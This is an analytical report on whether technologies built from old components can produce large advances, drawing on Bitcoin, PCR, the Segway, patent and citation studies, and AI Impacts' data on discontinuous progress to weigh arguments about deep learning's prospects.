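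If he is right, component age is misleading, because the products that overturn industries would typically be simple designs made from old parts. Looking only at the usual performance measure would also be a mistake, because such products at first look worse on it.

Critics of Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation have mostly attacked his choice of cases. The historian Jill Lepore argued in The New Yorker in 2014 that he had handpicked them, and that some of the companies he counted as casualties had done well for years afterwards. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked more systematically in 2015. They took 77 examples from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel and asked experts on each industry whether the leading firms had been steadily improving their products, whether those products had gone beyond what customers needed, whether the leaders could have responded,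 and whether they foundered because of the newcomer. Only seven of the 77 cases, or 9%, fitted the theory on all four counts.

Christensen, Michael Raynor and Rory McDonald restated the theory in Harvard Business Review that December but did not go through the 77 cases. They conceded that early versions had been incomplete and complained that people used the word "disruptive" for almost any successful newcomer. They also said that many disruptive entrants fail, which was always consistent with the theory.

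King and Baatartogtokh's result damages the theory as a general account of why firms fail. It is little evidence for or against the claim about components, because their four questions did not cover whether the products used off-the-shelf parts. Even if all 77 did, that would show only that such parts are common among successes. They may be just as common among failures, since most products use them.

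### Bitcoin

One or more people using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the design of Bitcoin in 2008. Narayanan and Clark (2017), in *Bitcoin's Academic Pedigree*, traced nearly all of Bitcoin's technical components to academic work from the 1980s and 1990s.

| Component | First published | Age in 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merkle trees, which summarise many records in one short code | 1980 | 28 years |
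| Cryptographic keys used as identities | 1981 | 27 years |
| Agreement among computers when some of them cheat | 1982 | 26 years |
| Linked timestamping | 1991 | 17 years |
| Proof of work | 1992 | 16 years |
| Proof of work in place of a register of members | 2005 | 3 years |

Digital cash dates from David Chaum's work in the early 1980s, but his systems needed a bank at the centre. Nobody had worked out how strangers on the internet could keep a shared list of payments without putting anyone in charge of it. Unless they agree on the list, someone can spend the same coin twice.

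The list's structure came from linked timestamping, which Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta designed in the early 1990s as a kind of digital notary. Each document carries a code computed from the one before it, so nobody can alter an old document without altering everything after it. Proof of work supplied a way to make an action take computing time. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed it in 1992 to deter spam by making senders spend a few seconds of computing time on each email, which is negligible for one message but prohibitive for a million. In a later version, Adam Back's hashcash, the sender has to find an input whose code begins with a set number of zeros. The only method is to keep guessing, and ten binary zeros take about 1,000 (2¹⁰) tries. Anyone can check the answer in one step.

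Bitcoin joins these parts as follows:

1. A payer signs a statement transferring some coins and broadcasts it.
2. Computers called miners collect recent payments into a block, which includes the code of the previous block.
3. The miners race to solve a proof-of-work puzzle that is specific to their block.
4. The winner publishes the block and receives newly created coins as a reward.
5. The other miners check the block and build on it if it is valid. If it isn't, they ignore it and the winner's reward disappears.

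Each earlier system lacked something on this list. Back thought of hashcash as a form of money, but its tokens couldn't pass from one person to another. Two proposals for digital money, b-money and bit gold, used proof of work to create coins and timestamping to record transfers, but they had no clear way to settle disagreements between the computers that kept the record. Simple majority voting fails on an open network because one person can pose as thousands of voters. Researchers on timestamping and on agreement between computers hadn't thought of paying participants to be honest.

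Nakamoto's design solves these problems together, and each solution depends on the others. People value the coins because the ledger is secure, miners want the reward because the coins have value, and the ledger is secure because many miners compete for the reward. This circular design made possible a ledger that anyone could join and nobody owned. Narayanan and Clark considered the design Nakamoto's real achievement.

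It is hard to identify a missing input that delayed Bitcoin. Computing had become cheaper and more people were online, but a small version would probably have run on the computers and networks of the late 1990s. More likely, Bitcoin was delayed because its parts lay in separate fields whose members seldom read each other's work. Bitcoin's design paper used ideas from the research on agreement between computers without citing it. Few people were in a position to try combining the parts, so the fact that nobody had done so by 2007 was only weak evidence that the combination wouldn't work. Many academics continued to argue informally that Bitcoin couldn't work after it was already working.

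Narayanan and Clark were also sceptical of private ledgers because their components were old. By 2017 banks were excited about "blockchains", which in many proposals meant a private ledger shared by a few known institutions. Such a ledger doesn't need mining or a currency, and its remaining parts, linked timestamping and methods of agreement, date from the 1990s or earlier. Narayanan and Clark therefore doubted that it was revolutionary. Their judgments of Bitcoin and of private ledgers both seem right to me. But the private ledgers left out Bitcoin's one new arrangement of parts, and that is a much better reason for doubt than the age of the parts, since Bitcoin has almost the same ones.

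The size of Bitcoin's impact is a separate question. The market value of all bitcoins passed $1 trillion in 2021, but that mostly reflects the price investors hope to sell at later.

### The polymerase chain reaction

PCR copies a chosen stretch of DNA, which consists of two paired strands. Heat separates the strands. As the mixture cools, two short pieces of synthetic DNA, called primers, attach at opposite ends of the stretch, one on each strand. An enzyme called DNA polymerase then extends each primer along its strand, turning one copy into two. Repeating the cycle *n* times gives up to 2ⁿ copies, so 30 cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion.

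Biochemists knew the main ingredients of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) long before anyone carried it out. They had identified DNA polymerase by 1957. In 1971 Kjell Kleppe and colleagues in Gobind Khorana's laboratory published a paper on "repair replication", in which polymerase fills in the missing part of a strand from a primer. At the end of the paper they described how two primers might yield two copies of the original DNA, and how one could repeat the cycle by adding "a fresh dose of the enzyme" each time. They reported no results for the two-primer version, and it attracted little attention, according to the review *Single-Cell Isolation and Gene Analysis*.

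Kary Mullis, a chemist at the biotechnology company Cetus, independently thought of the polymerase chain reaction while driving to his cabin one night in April 1983. He ran a laboratory that made short pieces of DNA for the rest of the company, and by then a machine was making them faster than his colleagues could use them. In his Nobel lecture, *The Polymerase Chain Reaction* (1993), Mullis recalled his initial disbelief: "It was too easy. Someone else would have done it". This is the main objection to new combinations of old parts, and Mullis tested it sensibly. That Monday he searched the library for any report that someone had succeeded or failed at the method, and he spent the week asking molecular biologists, none of whom could recall anyone trying it.

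Mullis's search of the abstracts had missed Kleppe's passage, but his conclusion was correct, because Kleppe's group had not published a trial either. He told the Nobel audience that every step had been done before and that "there was not a single unknown in the scheme". His colleagues were mostly indifferent, and according to National Geographic, they thought many of his ideas contained basic mistakes in biology.

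Mullis's first experiment, that September, failed. He had hoped to avoid repeatedly heating and cooling the tube. On December 16, 1983, after accepting that he would have to do so, he copied a short fragment of bacterial DNA. A team at Cetus took until November 1984 to get reliable results (Fore, Wiechers and Cook-Deegan, 2006, *The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property*). *Nature* rejected Mullis's paper on the theory as technical and unoriginal, which was close to what Kasper's engineers had said about Canon.

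The method still had a serious flaw that Kleppe's group had noted 12 years before Mullis's idea. Separating the strands takes about 95°C, which destroyed the polymerase, taken from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Someone had to open each tube and add more enzyme in every cycle, which meant 600 additions by hand for 20 samples and 30 cycles. The *E. coli* enzyme also worked best at 37°C, a temperature at which primers stick to places they only roughly match. Henry Erlich, one of the Cetus team, explained in The Scientist's *A Not-So-Simple Idea* that the team was therefore copying a lot of DNA it didn't want.

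The solution was Taq, the polymerase of *Thermus aquaticus*, a bacterium from hot springs in Yellowstone. David Gelfand and Susanne Stoffel purified it at Cetus in 1985. Saiki, Mullis and colleagues (1988) compared the two enzymes on a human gene. After 20 cycles both had multiplied the target about 280,000-fold. After 35 cycles the *E. coli* enzyme had levelled off at about 2.2 million-fold, while Taq had reached about 17 million-fold. Taq could copy stretches up to 2,000 units long, but the *E. coli* enzyme worked poorly beyond about 250. Taq also worked at 70°C, so poorly matched primers fell off before copying began. Most important for everyday use, the technician could add the enzyme once and let a machine change the temperature.

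Such machines went on sale in November 1987. The joint venture that made them and the chemicals increased its net sales from $4 million to more than $26 million within two years. Over a thousand papers in 1991 cited the original PCR publications, and Mullis shared the 1993 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Fore and colleagues estimate that the patents earned about $2 billion in royalties.

The missing part for automatic PCR was a heat-stable enzyme, which had already been isolated but not yet used in PCR. Its isolation was reported in 1976, from a master's student's project, and *DNA polymerases as useful reagents for biotechnology*, a history of these enzymes, notes that nobody then foresaw how famous it would become. There was little reason to want it until someone was cycling DNA between hot and cold.

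Two missing inputs probably explain why nobody took up Kleppe's idea between 1971 and 1983. Making the right primers requires knowing the DNA sequence at both ends of the target, and a practical way to read sequences arrived only in 1977. Making primers was also slow manual work until the early 1980s. The lack of a heat-stable enzyme doesn't explain the delay, since Mullis's first success did without one. When Mullis had his idea, the polymerase had been known for 26 years, but the last input he needed had been available for only about two. A forecaster who had asked what Kleppe's scheme lacked could have listed readable sequences, cheap primers and an enzyme that survives 95°C.

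The chemical company DuPont sued Cetus in 1989, arguing that papers from Khorana's laboratory had already described PCR. The US patent office re-examined Cetus's patents and upheld them in 1990. The examiner found the earlier descriptions too "indefinite and uncertain" to make PCR obvious, and noted that they never mentioned exponential copying. A jury also upheld the patents in February 1991. One argument in Cetus's favour was that nobody had done PCR during a gap of nearly 15 years. In patent law, such a gap is evidence that a combination was hard to see, though the usual objection is that it shows the combination doesn't work.

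### A good combination that failed

The inventor Dean Kamen unveiled the Segway, a two-wheeled platform that stayed upright and moved when its rider leaned, in December 2001. It was at least as ingenious as a proximity aligner. Its gyroscopic and tilt sensors, electric motors, rechargeable batteries and microprocessors were all familiar, but nobody had combined them in a product like this. The machine was well engineered and did what Kamen promised, but it sold far more slowly than he expected. He predicted that the factory would be making 10,000 a week by the end of 2002. When production stopped in July 2020, the company had sold about 140,000, or 14 weeks' output at that rate.

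The Segway cost about $5,000, many cities restricted it on pavements, and people could walk, cycle or drive for most trips. A list of its components would not have revealed these obstacles. The components were old, like Bitcoin's, and the new arrangement worked, like Canon's, but people wanted the result less.

Proof of work also failed in its original role as a defence against spam. It was sound in theory, but some computers solve the puzzles far faster than others, and a spammer could have bought special hardware to solve them. Bitcoin used it successfully for a different job about 17 years after its invention.

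### What chosen cases can establish

A single good case is enough to refute the claim that old parts *cannot* produce a large change. PCR greatly changed laboratory biology, and the aligners greatly changed the fortunes of companies. These cases refute the strongest form of the argument against deep learning from the age of its techniques.

Most forecasters would make a weaker claim, that old parts make a large change *less likely*, and these cases provide little evidence for or against it. Testing it requires four counts: technologies with old parts that had large effects, those with old parts that had small effects, and the same two counts for technologies with new parts. Case studies of famous successes provide only the first. Ten famous combinations of old parts could have come from 50 attempts or 50,000, and the case studies would not show which.

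Hindsight also shapes these histories. Narayanan and Clark looked for Bitcoin's ancestors because Bitcoin had succeeded. DuPont had a financial reason to find the most PCR-like passage in two decades of biochemistry. If PCR had not succeeded, hardly anyone would now read the end of Kleppe's 1971 paper.

Near misses help with part of this. Kasper and Canon used the same components, Kleppe's group and Mullis had very similar schemes, and b-money had several of Bitcoin's pieces. Because the parts were nearly the same within each pair, something else must explain the different outcomes: the links between the parts, an input that had since become cheap, or a reason for strangers to join. But scholars found these near misses by working backwards from successes, so these cases can't supply a base rate. A base rate requires a large set of combinations recorded before anyone knew which would matter,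 and some measure of what became of them. Patent offices and scientific journals have been accumulating both for more than a century.

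## What patents and papers show about the age of parts

Researchers have used patents and journal articles to count how many inventions contain anything new and to check whether work built on old knowledge does worse.

### How many inventions contain a new function

Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues used the codes that the US Patent Office attached to patents from 1790 to 2010 in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014). Each code stands for a narrow technical function. Code 505/160, for example, covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring or testing. An examiner gives a patent one or more codes for whatever is new about it, and asks for a new code if no existing one fits. The Office adds the new code to any earlier patents that had the function, so a code's first appearance is a fair guide to when inventors first patented that function.

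Until about 1870, the number of technology codes grew as fast as the number of patents. It then almost stopped growing, rising only from about 150,000 in the late nineteenth century to about 161,000 at the time of the study. The Patent Office granted roughly 7 million patents over that later period, so at most about one in 600 can have introduced a function that no earlier patent had. (This ratio is a rough calculation, not a figure from Youn and colleagues.) Invention didn't slow down, however. Throughout the two centuries, about 60% of new patents used a combination of codes that nobody had patented before, and the rest reused an existing one.

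These figures nearly settle one version of the argument from old parts. A patent or paper counts as a hit here if it ends up in the top 5% of its field and year by citations received. Even if every patent with a new function became a hit, which is unrealistic, about 4.85% of the others would still be hits. Learning that an invention uses only known functions should therefore lower a forecaster's estimate that it will be a hit from 5% to 4.85% at most. Nearly every invention uses only known functions, including nearly every important one.

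Patent codes divide inventions into parts at only one possible level of detail, and more parts would count as new under finer codes. But the codes apply the same level to every invention.

Youn and colleagues also found that how often inventors used a function didn't depend on how long it had been available. Over half of all US patents date from after 1980, so a function from 1850 and one from 1950 have had fairly similar opportunities to be used, and inventors don't seem to have avoided the older one. This is some evidence against the idea that people use up old components.

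The 40% of patents that reuse a combination bear on the earlier question of whether inventors choose combinations well. If inventors picked at random from 10,000 functions, the same combination would come up twice only about once in 10,000 tries, so they clearly return to particular combinations on purpose. Patents can't show whether inventors also overlook good combinations, because combinations nobody thought of don't appear in them.

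### Mostly recent knowledge, with some that is much older

Almost every invention has old parts, so it is more useful to ask how old they are. Researchers usually estimate this from the works that a paper or patent cites. Mukherjee, Romero and colleagues (2017) did this for 28.4 million scientific papers and 5.4 million US patents in *The nearly universal link between the age of past knowledge and tomorrow's breakthroughs*.

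The study described each reference list with two numbers. The mean age is the average number of years between the cited works and the work citing them. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of those ages divided by their mean, measures how spread out the ages are. Suppose one paper cites works that are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 years old, and another cites works that are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 years old. Both have a mean age of 10, but the coefficient of variation is 0.14 for the first and 1.5 for the second.

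Splitting each measure into low and high gives four groups. Papers with a low mean age and a high variation were hits at 2.2 times the background rate of 5%. Papers that centred on old work, with a high mean age and a low variation, were hits at about half the background rate. The pattern held in nearly every field.

*Toward a more scientific science* (Azoulay, Graff-Zivin and colleagues, 2018), a collection of short research summaries, includes one by Brian Uzzi, who worked on the study, and Dashun Wang. Uzzi and Wang call the favourable group the "hotspot", put its mean reference age at about five years, and estimate that 75% of papers and patents fall outside it. If the quarter of papers inside it have an 11% hit rate, the rest must average about 3% for the overall rate to be 5%.

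A paper in the hotspot has about an 11% chance of being a hit, compared with 5% for papers overall and about 2.5% for those centred on old work. The best group does more than four times as well as the worst, but this is still weak evidence about any single paper, since about eight in nine papers in the best group are not hits. Predicting that no paper centred on old work will be a hit is right 97.5% of the time, but predicting that no paper at all will be a hit is right 95% of the time, without looking at any references.

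The favourable profile, a low mean age with high variation, requires a reference list in which most entries are recent and a few are much older. So a few old components among many new ones are, if anything, a good sign, and a shortage of recent ones is a bad sign. This differs from the intuition that newer parts are better.

### Where the patent studies agree

Ke, Teng and Min (2024), in *Relying on recent and temporally dispersed science predicts breakthrough inventions*, examined 3.7 million US patents granted from 1976 to 2009. Only 12.5% of them cited any scientific papers. Within that group, patents that cited younger papers received more citations over the following ten years, and so did patents that cited papers with more varied ages.

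To make the effects easier to compare, the table below starts from a 5% chance of a hit and shows how each piece of information would change it. The regression results hold other measured features constant. Ke and colleagues report most of their effects as changes in odds, and the conversion to probabilities is this report's own.

| What a forecaster learns | Chance of a hit |
| --- | --- |
| The patent contains no new function | at least 4.85% |
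| The patents it cites are ten years older on average | 3.8% |
| The papers it cites are ten years older on average | 4.3% |
| The papers it cites have above-average variation in age | 6.5% |
| The patents it cites have above-average variation in age | 7.7% |
| It cites at least one scientific paper | 9.8% |
| A paper's references centre on old work | 2.5% |
| A paper's references are in the hotspot | 11% |

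A ten-year increase in mean age lowers the chance of a hit by only about a percentage point, even though ten years is large relative to the averages for this group, about nine years for cited patents and eleven for cited papers. The variation in ages matters more. For cited patents, a one-standard-deviation increase in the coefficient of variation raises the odds of a hit by 32%, while a one-standard-deviation increase in mean age lowers them by 16%. Knowing that a patent cites any science helps predict a hit nearly as much as knowing that a paper is in the hotspot.

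These models explained little. Their pseudo R² was about 0.06, on a scale where 0 means a model predicts no better than the background rate and 1 means it predicts perfectly. The models also included the number of inventors, the number of references and the quality of the cited science, so a model using only the ages would score lower.

Two older studies are consistent with this. Nerkar (2003), in *Old Is Gold?*, found that patents had more impact when they combined recent knowledge with knowledge from a long span of years. Heeley and Jacobson (2008), in *The recency of technological inputs and financial performance*, studied the question using stock returns. According to Ke and colleagues, Heeley and Jacobson's explanation is that old knowledge leaves fewer valuable combinations to find and more room for competitors to produce similar ideas. This is close to the premise that people have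 already found most of what old components can do, but it means only that fewer opportunities remain on average.

Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, studied the age of parts through concepts instead of citations. They mapped which concepts had appeared together in 34 million papers and looked for papers whose new link between two concepts left a ring of connected ideas with an unexplored hole in the middle. Only 0.84% of papers did this. These papers tended to link younger concepts, and their odds of reaching the top 1% by citations were 1.58 times those of papers that linked nothing new, so a 1% chance becomes about 1.6%. More than a quarter of all papers introduced a new pair of concepts without opening a hole, and they were no more likely to reach the top 1% than papers that linked nothing new.

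### Where they conflict

Two studies found opposite trends in the hotspot's advantage. Mukherjee and colleagues, who looked at all the references in a patent or paper, found that the hotspot had become more predictive over time. Ke and colleagues, who looked at the scientific papers that patents cite, found that it had become less predictive. In the 1970s, patents citing young and varied science were 2.8 times as likely to be hits as patents citing old and uniform science. The ratio fell to 1.9 in the 1980s, 1.7 in the 1990s and 1.5 in the 2000s. Both trends may be correct because the studies measured different things, but a forecaster can't assume that an advantage measured on old data still applies.

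The studies also differ on very old knowledge. Most treat age as a steady disadvantage, but Kok, Faems and de Faria (2019), in *Dusting off the knowledge shelves*, measured how long a component had gone unused before inventors took it up again. In both fuel cell and wind energy patents, an invention's value fell as that interval grew, but rose again for components unused for more than about 20 years. The interval differs from a component's age, since a forty-year-old technique that everyone uses has an interval of zero. Backpropagation had a long interval in some fields before 2012.

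If this result holds more widely, a straight line through the averages would mislead forecasters about revivals of neglected techniques, which are the cases in dispute. But most neglected techniques are never revived, and their absence from the data creates a selection bias that makes neglected techniques look better than they are. Someone who revives a technique after 25 years probably has a specific reason, such as a newly available input.

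There are plausible arguments for building on either old or new knowledge. Ke and colleagues collect arguments that older knowledge is more reliable, cheaper to use and easier for other people to accept. They also cite evidence that lenders are reluctant to accept patents based on very new technology as collateral. But firms that keep using familiar knowledge may stop learning better methods. All of this evidence is observational. For instance, larger teams cite hotspot literature more often than people working alone and also get more citations, so some of the link between citing that literature and being cited may come from team size.

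### The Transformer's reference list

"Attention Is All You Need" (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the Transformer and turned out to be important, lists 40 references. Subtracting each reference's year from 2017 gives a mean age of 3.5 years and a coefficient of variation of 1.56 (this report's calculation). Half of the references date from 2016 or 2017, and the oldest is from 1993.

That puts the paper in or very near the hotspot, with a mean age below five years and ages that vary a great deal. In June 2017, a forecaster using the figures from Mukherjee and colleagues would have given it about an 11% chance of being a hit. It became one of the most cited papers of the century, so the indicator moved the forecast in the right direction, but not by much.

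The list is less helpful as an inventory of parts, because its six oldest entries account for nearly all of the variation and none of them is a component of the Transformer.

- Four belong to a side experiment on parsing English sentences: the 1993 collection of parsed text used for training, and three rival parsers from 2006 and 2009.
- A 2001 work explains why earlier networks struggled to connect distant words.
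- The 1997 paper on long short-term memory describes the kind of network that the Transformer was meant to replace.

Without those six, the mean age falls to 1.4 years and the coefficient of variation to 0.81. None of the entries that do name a technique inside the model or its training dates from before 2013.

The citations leave out the oldest components. Vaswani and colleagues gave no source for backpropagation, which trained the network. They also gave none for the softmax function, which turns a set of scores into probabilities, or for the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero. By 2017 these were so well known in the field that they needed no citation. For byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting words into common fragments, they cited papers from the previous two years, although Philip Gage had published it as a data compression method in 1994.

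The reference list makes the Transformer look as if it consisted of techniques about three years old, yet a few months later Somers could write that deep learning still rested on an idea from 1986. Adding the 1986 backpropagation paper to the list would raise the mean age only to 4.1 years, because one old component barely changes a mean over dozens of references, even when everything else depends on it. The citation studies are therefore evidence of how recent the literature people work from is, which is different from the age of components in the argument about deep learning. The two probably correlate, but a result about one should not be treated as a result about the other.

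### Surprising combinations and displaced ideas

Instead of the age of parts, a forecaster might look for surprising combinations. Uzzi and Wang report that hit papers mix familiar and novel combinations of earlier work in a ratio of roughly 90 to 10, and that papers with this mixture are at least twice as likely to be hits as the average paper. But Li and colleagues found, across 41 million papers, that surprising combinations are associated with less displacement of earlier ideas.

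They measured surprise by how rarely the journals in a paper's reference list appear together in other lists, compared with chance. For displacement they used the disruption index, which sorts later papers into three types. Let *Nᵢ* be the number that cite the new paper but none of its references, *Nⱼ* the number that cite both, and *Nₖ* the number that cite only the references. Then:

*D* = (*Nᵢ* − *Nⱼ*) / (*Nᵢ* + *Nⱼ* + *Nₖ*)

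If 80 later papers cite only the new work, 20 cite both the new work and its references, and 100 cite only its references, *D* is (80 − 20)/200, or 0.3. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, because later papers cited it without citing the earlier work it referenced. The 2001 draft of the human genome scores −0.005.

Papers with more surprising reference lists had lower disruption scores in every discipline, period and team size that Li and colleagues examined. Such papers can still attract many citations, because an unusual combination often extends an established idea to a new area and is cited there without replacing anything. *The double-edged sword of recombination* reports a similar split in 2,384 nanotechnology patents, where the patents that started new topics tended to come from narrow search.

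Li and colleagues' main example of a breakthrough from narrow search is Alan Turing's paper on computable numbers, which founded the theory of computing. Its seven references were all conventional for a mathematical logician. If the paper is dated to 1937, the same calculation gives them a mean age of 5 years and a coefficient of variation of about 1. This is much the same age profile as that of the Transformer paper's references, although neither case proves anything about the average.

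Li and colleagues also checked 3,382 papers that exist both as an early draft and as a published article. When the published version had a more surprising reference list than the draft, its disruption score tended to be lower. This comparison usefully holds the topic and authors constant, but the effect is tiny, with a slope of −0.0009 per unit of surprise on an index that runs from −1 to 1. The effect may also come from longer reference lists. In the example Li and colleagues give, revision increased the list from 18 references to 33. A longer list gives later authors more chances to cite something on it, which increases *Nⱼ* and *Nₖ* and lowers *D* even if the idea is the same.

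They used a language model to classify disruptive papers as advances in theory or in method, and found that new theories tended to come soon after the idea they displaced, while new methods took longer. Turing's paper came six years after the Kurt Gödel paper it overtook. Watts and Strogatz's 1998 mathematical model of small-world networks came 31 years after Stanley Milgram's experiment on the same question. Deep learning is mostly a method, so if this pattern is typical, a long delay is more normal for it than for a new theory.

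### Older scientists cite older work

The age of a reference list depends partly on the age of the person who wrote it. Cui and colleagues followed 12.5 million scientists in a study published in *Science* in May 2026. According to Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news service, the average age of the papers a scientist cites rises by about one month for each year the scientist ages. The paper a scientist cites most over a career typically came out two years before the scientist's first publication. As scientists age, their work becomes less disruptive and combines earlier work in more novel ways.

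At one month per year of a researcher's age, someone 30 years older than a colleague would cite papers 2.5 years older on average, even for identical work. This difference is small compared with the ten-year gap in the table above, but it has nothing to do with the components of what either researcher makes.

The wider conclusions are in dispute. Cui and colleagues compared the United States, which ended mandatory retirement for professors in 1994, with the United Kingdom, and concluded that the change caused American scientists to cite older literature. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) objects that the difference is about three months in the average age of cited articles, and that the average age of references has been rising for a century, since well before the policy changed. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026), which covers 3 million scientists and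 49 million publications, found that the decline with age occurs in people who stay specialised, while those who keep moving between fields go on innovating. The 12.5-million-scientist study isn't independent of the 41-million-paper one, because Lingfei Wu is a senior author of the first and one of the three authors of the second, and both rely on the disruption index.

Scientists' deaths provide better evidence that established researchers can hold back new ideas. Azoulay and Graff-Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died early, at a median age of 61. Afterwards, the scientists' collaborators published much less, while outsiders published more in the same areas, and the outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. A combination of known parts might therefore go untried for years because a few people discourage others from entering the field. This is another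 way *q*, the chance that somebody would already have made a workable combination, could stay low.

### Does AI advance in larger steps than other fields?

The economist Robin Hanson has used citations to ask whether discoveries in AI are unusually large. In a 2018 blog post, *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, he argued against people who expected one project to leap far ahead of all the others. Such a leap would be likely only if AI progress came in a few big lumps. In most fields, he wrote, many small innovations supply most of the value.

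Hanson proposed checking this with citations. Larger advances attract more citations, so a field that progresses in larger lumps should have a more unequal distribution of them. A review published in *Science* that month had shown that when each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, the distributions for most disciplines fall on nearly the same curve. If AI progress were unusually lumpy, AI papers should depart from that curve, and he expected that they would not.

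The argument is good because he identifies an observation that would have changed his mind. It also puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI differs from other sciences in this respect, since they have to explain why other fields, including some that have had their own revolutions, look so similar to one another.

Hanson acknowledged one weakness in the citation evidence himself. Citations might reflect a paper's rank within its field and not the size of its contribution, in which case every field would show the same curve however lumpy its progress was. He thought this unlikely, but competition for limited attention could produce something like it. Also, hundreds of thousands of ordinary papers determine the shape of the curve, so a single paper can change a field without visibly changing the distribution. The Transformer paper, for example, has over 100,000 citations, probably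 more than a thousand times the average for its field and year.

The third weakness is that researchers eventually stop citing the largest advances. An idea becomes so familiar that people use it without citing its source, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation." Backpropagation, for example, is absent from the Transformer paper. Citation counts would therefore understate the biggest steps in any field, especially in a field where one method has become universal. Hanson's argument is still a reason to assume at first that AI research resembles other research, but it is a much weaker reason to rule out one exceptional step.

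### From citations to effects

Ke and colleagues cite 1990 work by Manuel Trajtenberg showing that a patent's citations correlate with its technical and economic value. But citations come from other inventors and researchers, and a technology's effect on everyone else can be quite different. OpenAI released ChatGPT with a blog post and no scientific paper, so the most striking case in the dispute has no reference list to analyse.

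Youn and colleagues point out that US law limits each patent to a single invention, so a jet engine can't be patented as a whole, though its many components can. If so, patent data mostly describe improvements to parts and will tend to miss the arrangement of parts, which is how Canon beat Kasper and how Bitcoin differed from its predecessors.

How long a study counts citations also matters. Ke and colleagues counted them for ten years. Kleppe's 1971 description of a two-primer reaction would have looked like a failure for that whole period, since Mullis didn't have his idea for PCR until 1983.

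Hits are far more common than technologies that change the economy, as some people expect deep learning to do. One paper or patent in 20 is a hit, which comes to about 270,000 patents and 1.4 million papers in the data that Mukherjee and colleagues used. An effect measured at the top 5% may grow or shrink among rarer successes. Ke and colleagues found that patents citing science had 96% higher odds than other patents of being in the top 10%, 117% higher odds of being in the top 5%, and 171% higher odds of being in the top 1%. The penalty for old knowledge might grow in the same way, or the revival of neglected techniques might reverse it. Too few technologies have changed whole economies for anyone to estimate which.

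Finally, a citation count doesn't show whether progress was sudden. Of two patents with 500 citations each, one might cover a steady improvement that was widely needed, and the other a device that improved performance as much in one year as the old trend would have in 50. To tell them apart, forecasters need a record of performance, such as speed, size, cost or strength, that goes back far enough to show the earlier trend.

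## Sudden jumps in historical technology trends

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a small research group that studies how AI may develop, covers trends in ship sizes, bridge spans, explosives, superconductors, chess programs and other things that people have measured for decades or centuries. The group started the investigation in 2015 and last made large changes to it in 2020. It wanted a baseline for AI. If other technologies had hardly ever jumped ahead of their own past trends, a forecaster would need strong reasons to expect AI to do so.

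### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the group's procedure for sizing a jump in years of earlier progress:

1. Choose a measure, such as the weight of cotton one worker can clean in a day, and list its record values over time.
2. At each new record, decide whether the earlier records look more like a straight line or an exponential curve, and find the average yearly rate of progress along it.
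3. Work out how many years that rate would have needed to produce the new gain.
4. Subtract the years that really passed since the last record.

Suppose the earlier trend runs from a value *m₀* in year *t₀* to *m₁* in year *t₁*, and the new record is *m₂* in year *t₂*. The size of the jump, *D*, is then:

Straight line: *D* = (*m₂* − *m₁*)/*r* − (*t₂* − *t₁*), where *r* = (*m₁* − *m₀*)/(*t₁* − *t₀*)

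Exponential: *D* = ln(*m₂*/*m₁*)/*g* − (*t₂* − *t₁*), where *g* = ln(*m₁*/*m₀*)/(*t₁* − *t₀*)

In the group's example, a record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. The 200-unit rise equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. If the record had started at 100 units, 250 years before it reached 600, an exponential curve with growth of about 0.7% a year would also fit those two points. On that curve, the rise from 600 to 800 equals only 40 years of progress, so the jump is 35 years.

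The same arithmetic reproduces the published figures. A superconductor is a material that carries electric current without resistance below some temperature. The highest such temperature on record rose from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to 35 in 1986, or 0.41 a year. In 1987 a new material, YBa2Cu3O7, reached 93. Those 58 extra degrees were worth 141 years, and one year had passed, so the jump was 140 years. For explosives the group used an exponential. The strength of the best explosive per kilogram, relative to TNT, rose from about 0.5 to 1.85 between the years 800 and 1942. Early nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, a jump of some 6,800 years. (A straight line would have made it 3.8 million.)

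The researchers recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new record to be a real departure from it.

Some sudden changes don't count under these rules. If a measure stands still for a century and then makes up the century's expected progress in a day, *D* is zero. A measure that goes from nothing to something has no earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities) gives the example of a brand of scooter whose numbers went from zero to one on the first day of production, which is an infinite number of years' progress. Excluding such cases is sensible, but it also excludes inventions like Röntgen's X-ray pictures, which had no earlier trend.

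### The results

The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology.

| | More than 10 years | 100 years or more | 100 years or more, and robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

One event can cause several jumps if it sets records on several measures. On average, large robust jumps made up 14% of a trend's total progress, or 38% among the 12 trends that had any. The average trend had about one chance in a thousand of such a jump in any given year.

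These results surprised the researchers. On the earlier page with the scooter example, the group had called jumps of more than ten years rare and said it had verified around five. By 2020, Grace thought large jumps were more common than she had previously believed, though "still not that common".

These rates are best read as upper limits, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They gathered around 90 suggestions by asking on social media, offering a bounty, and searching for images of graphs with an abrupt rise, then kept those that looked promising and had usable data. Trends that nobody suspected of jumping were unlikely to be included, so the share of ordinary trends with a large robust jump is probably lower than the 32% in the sample, perhaps much lower. These limits are approximate, since the researchers studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside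 them.

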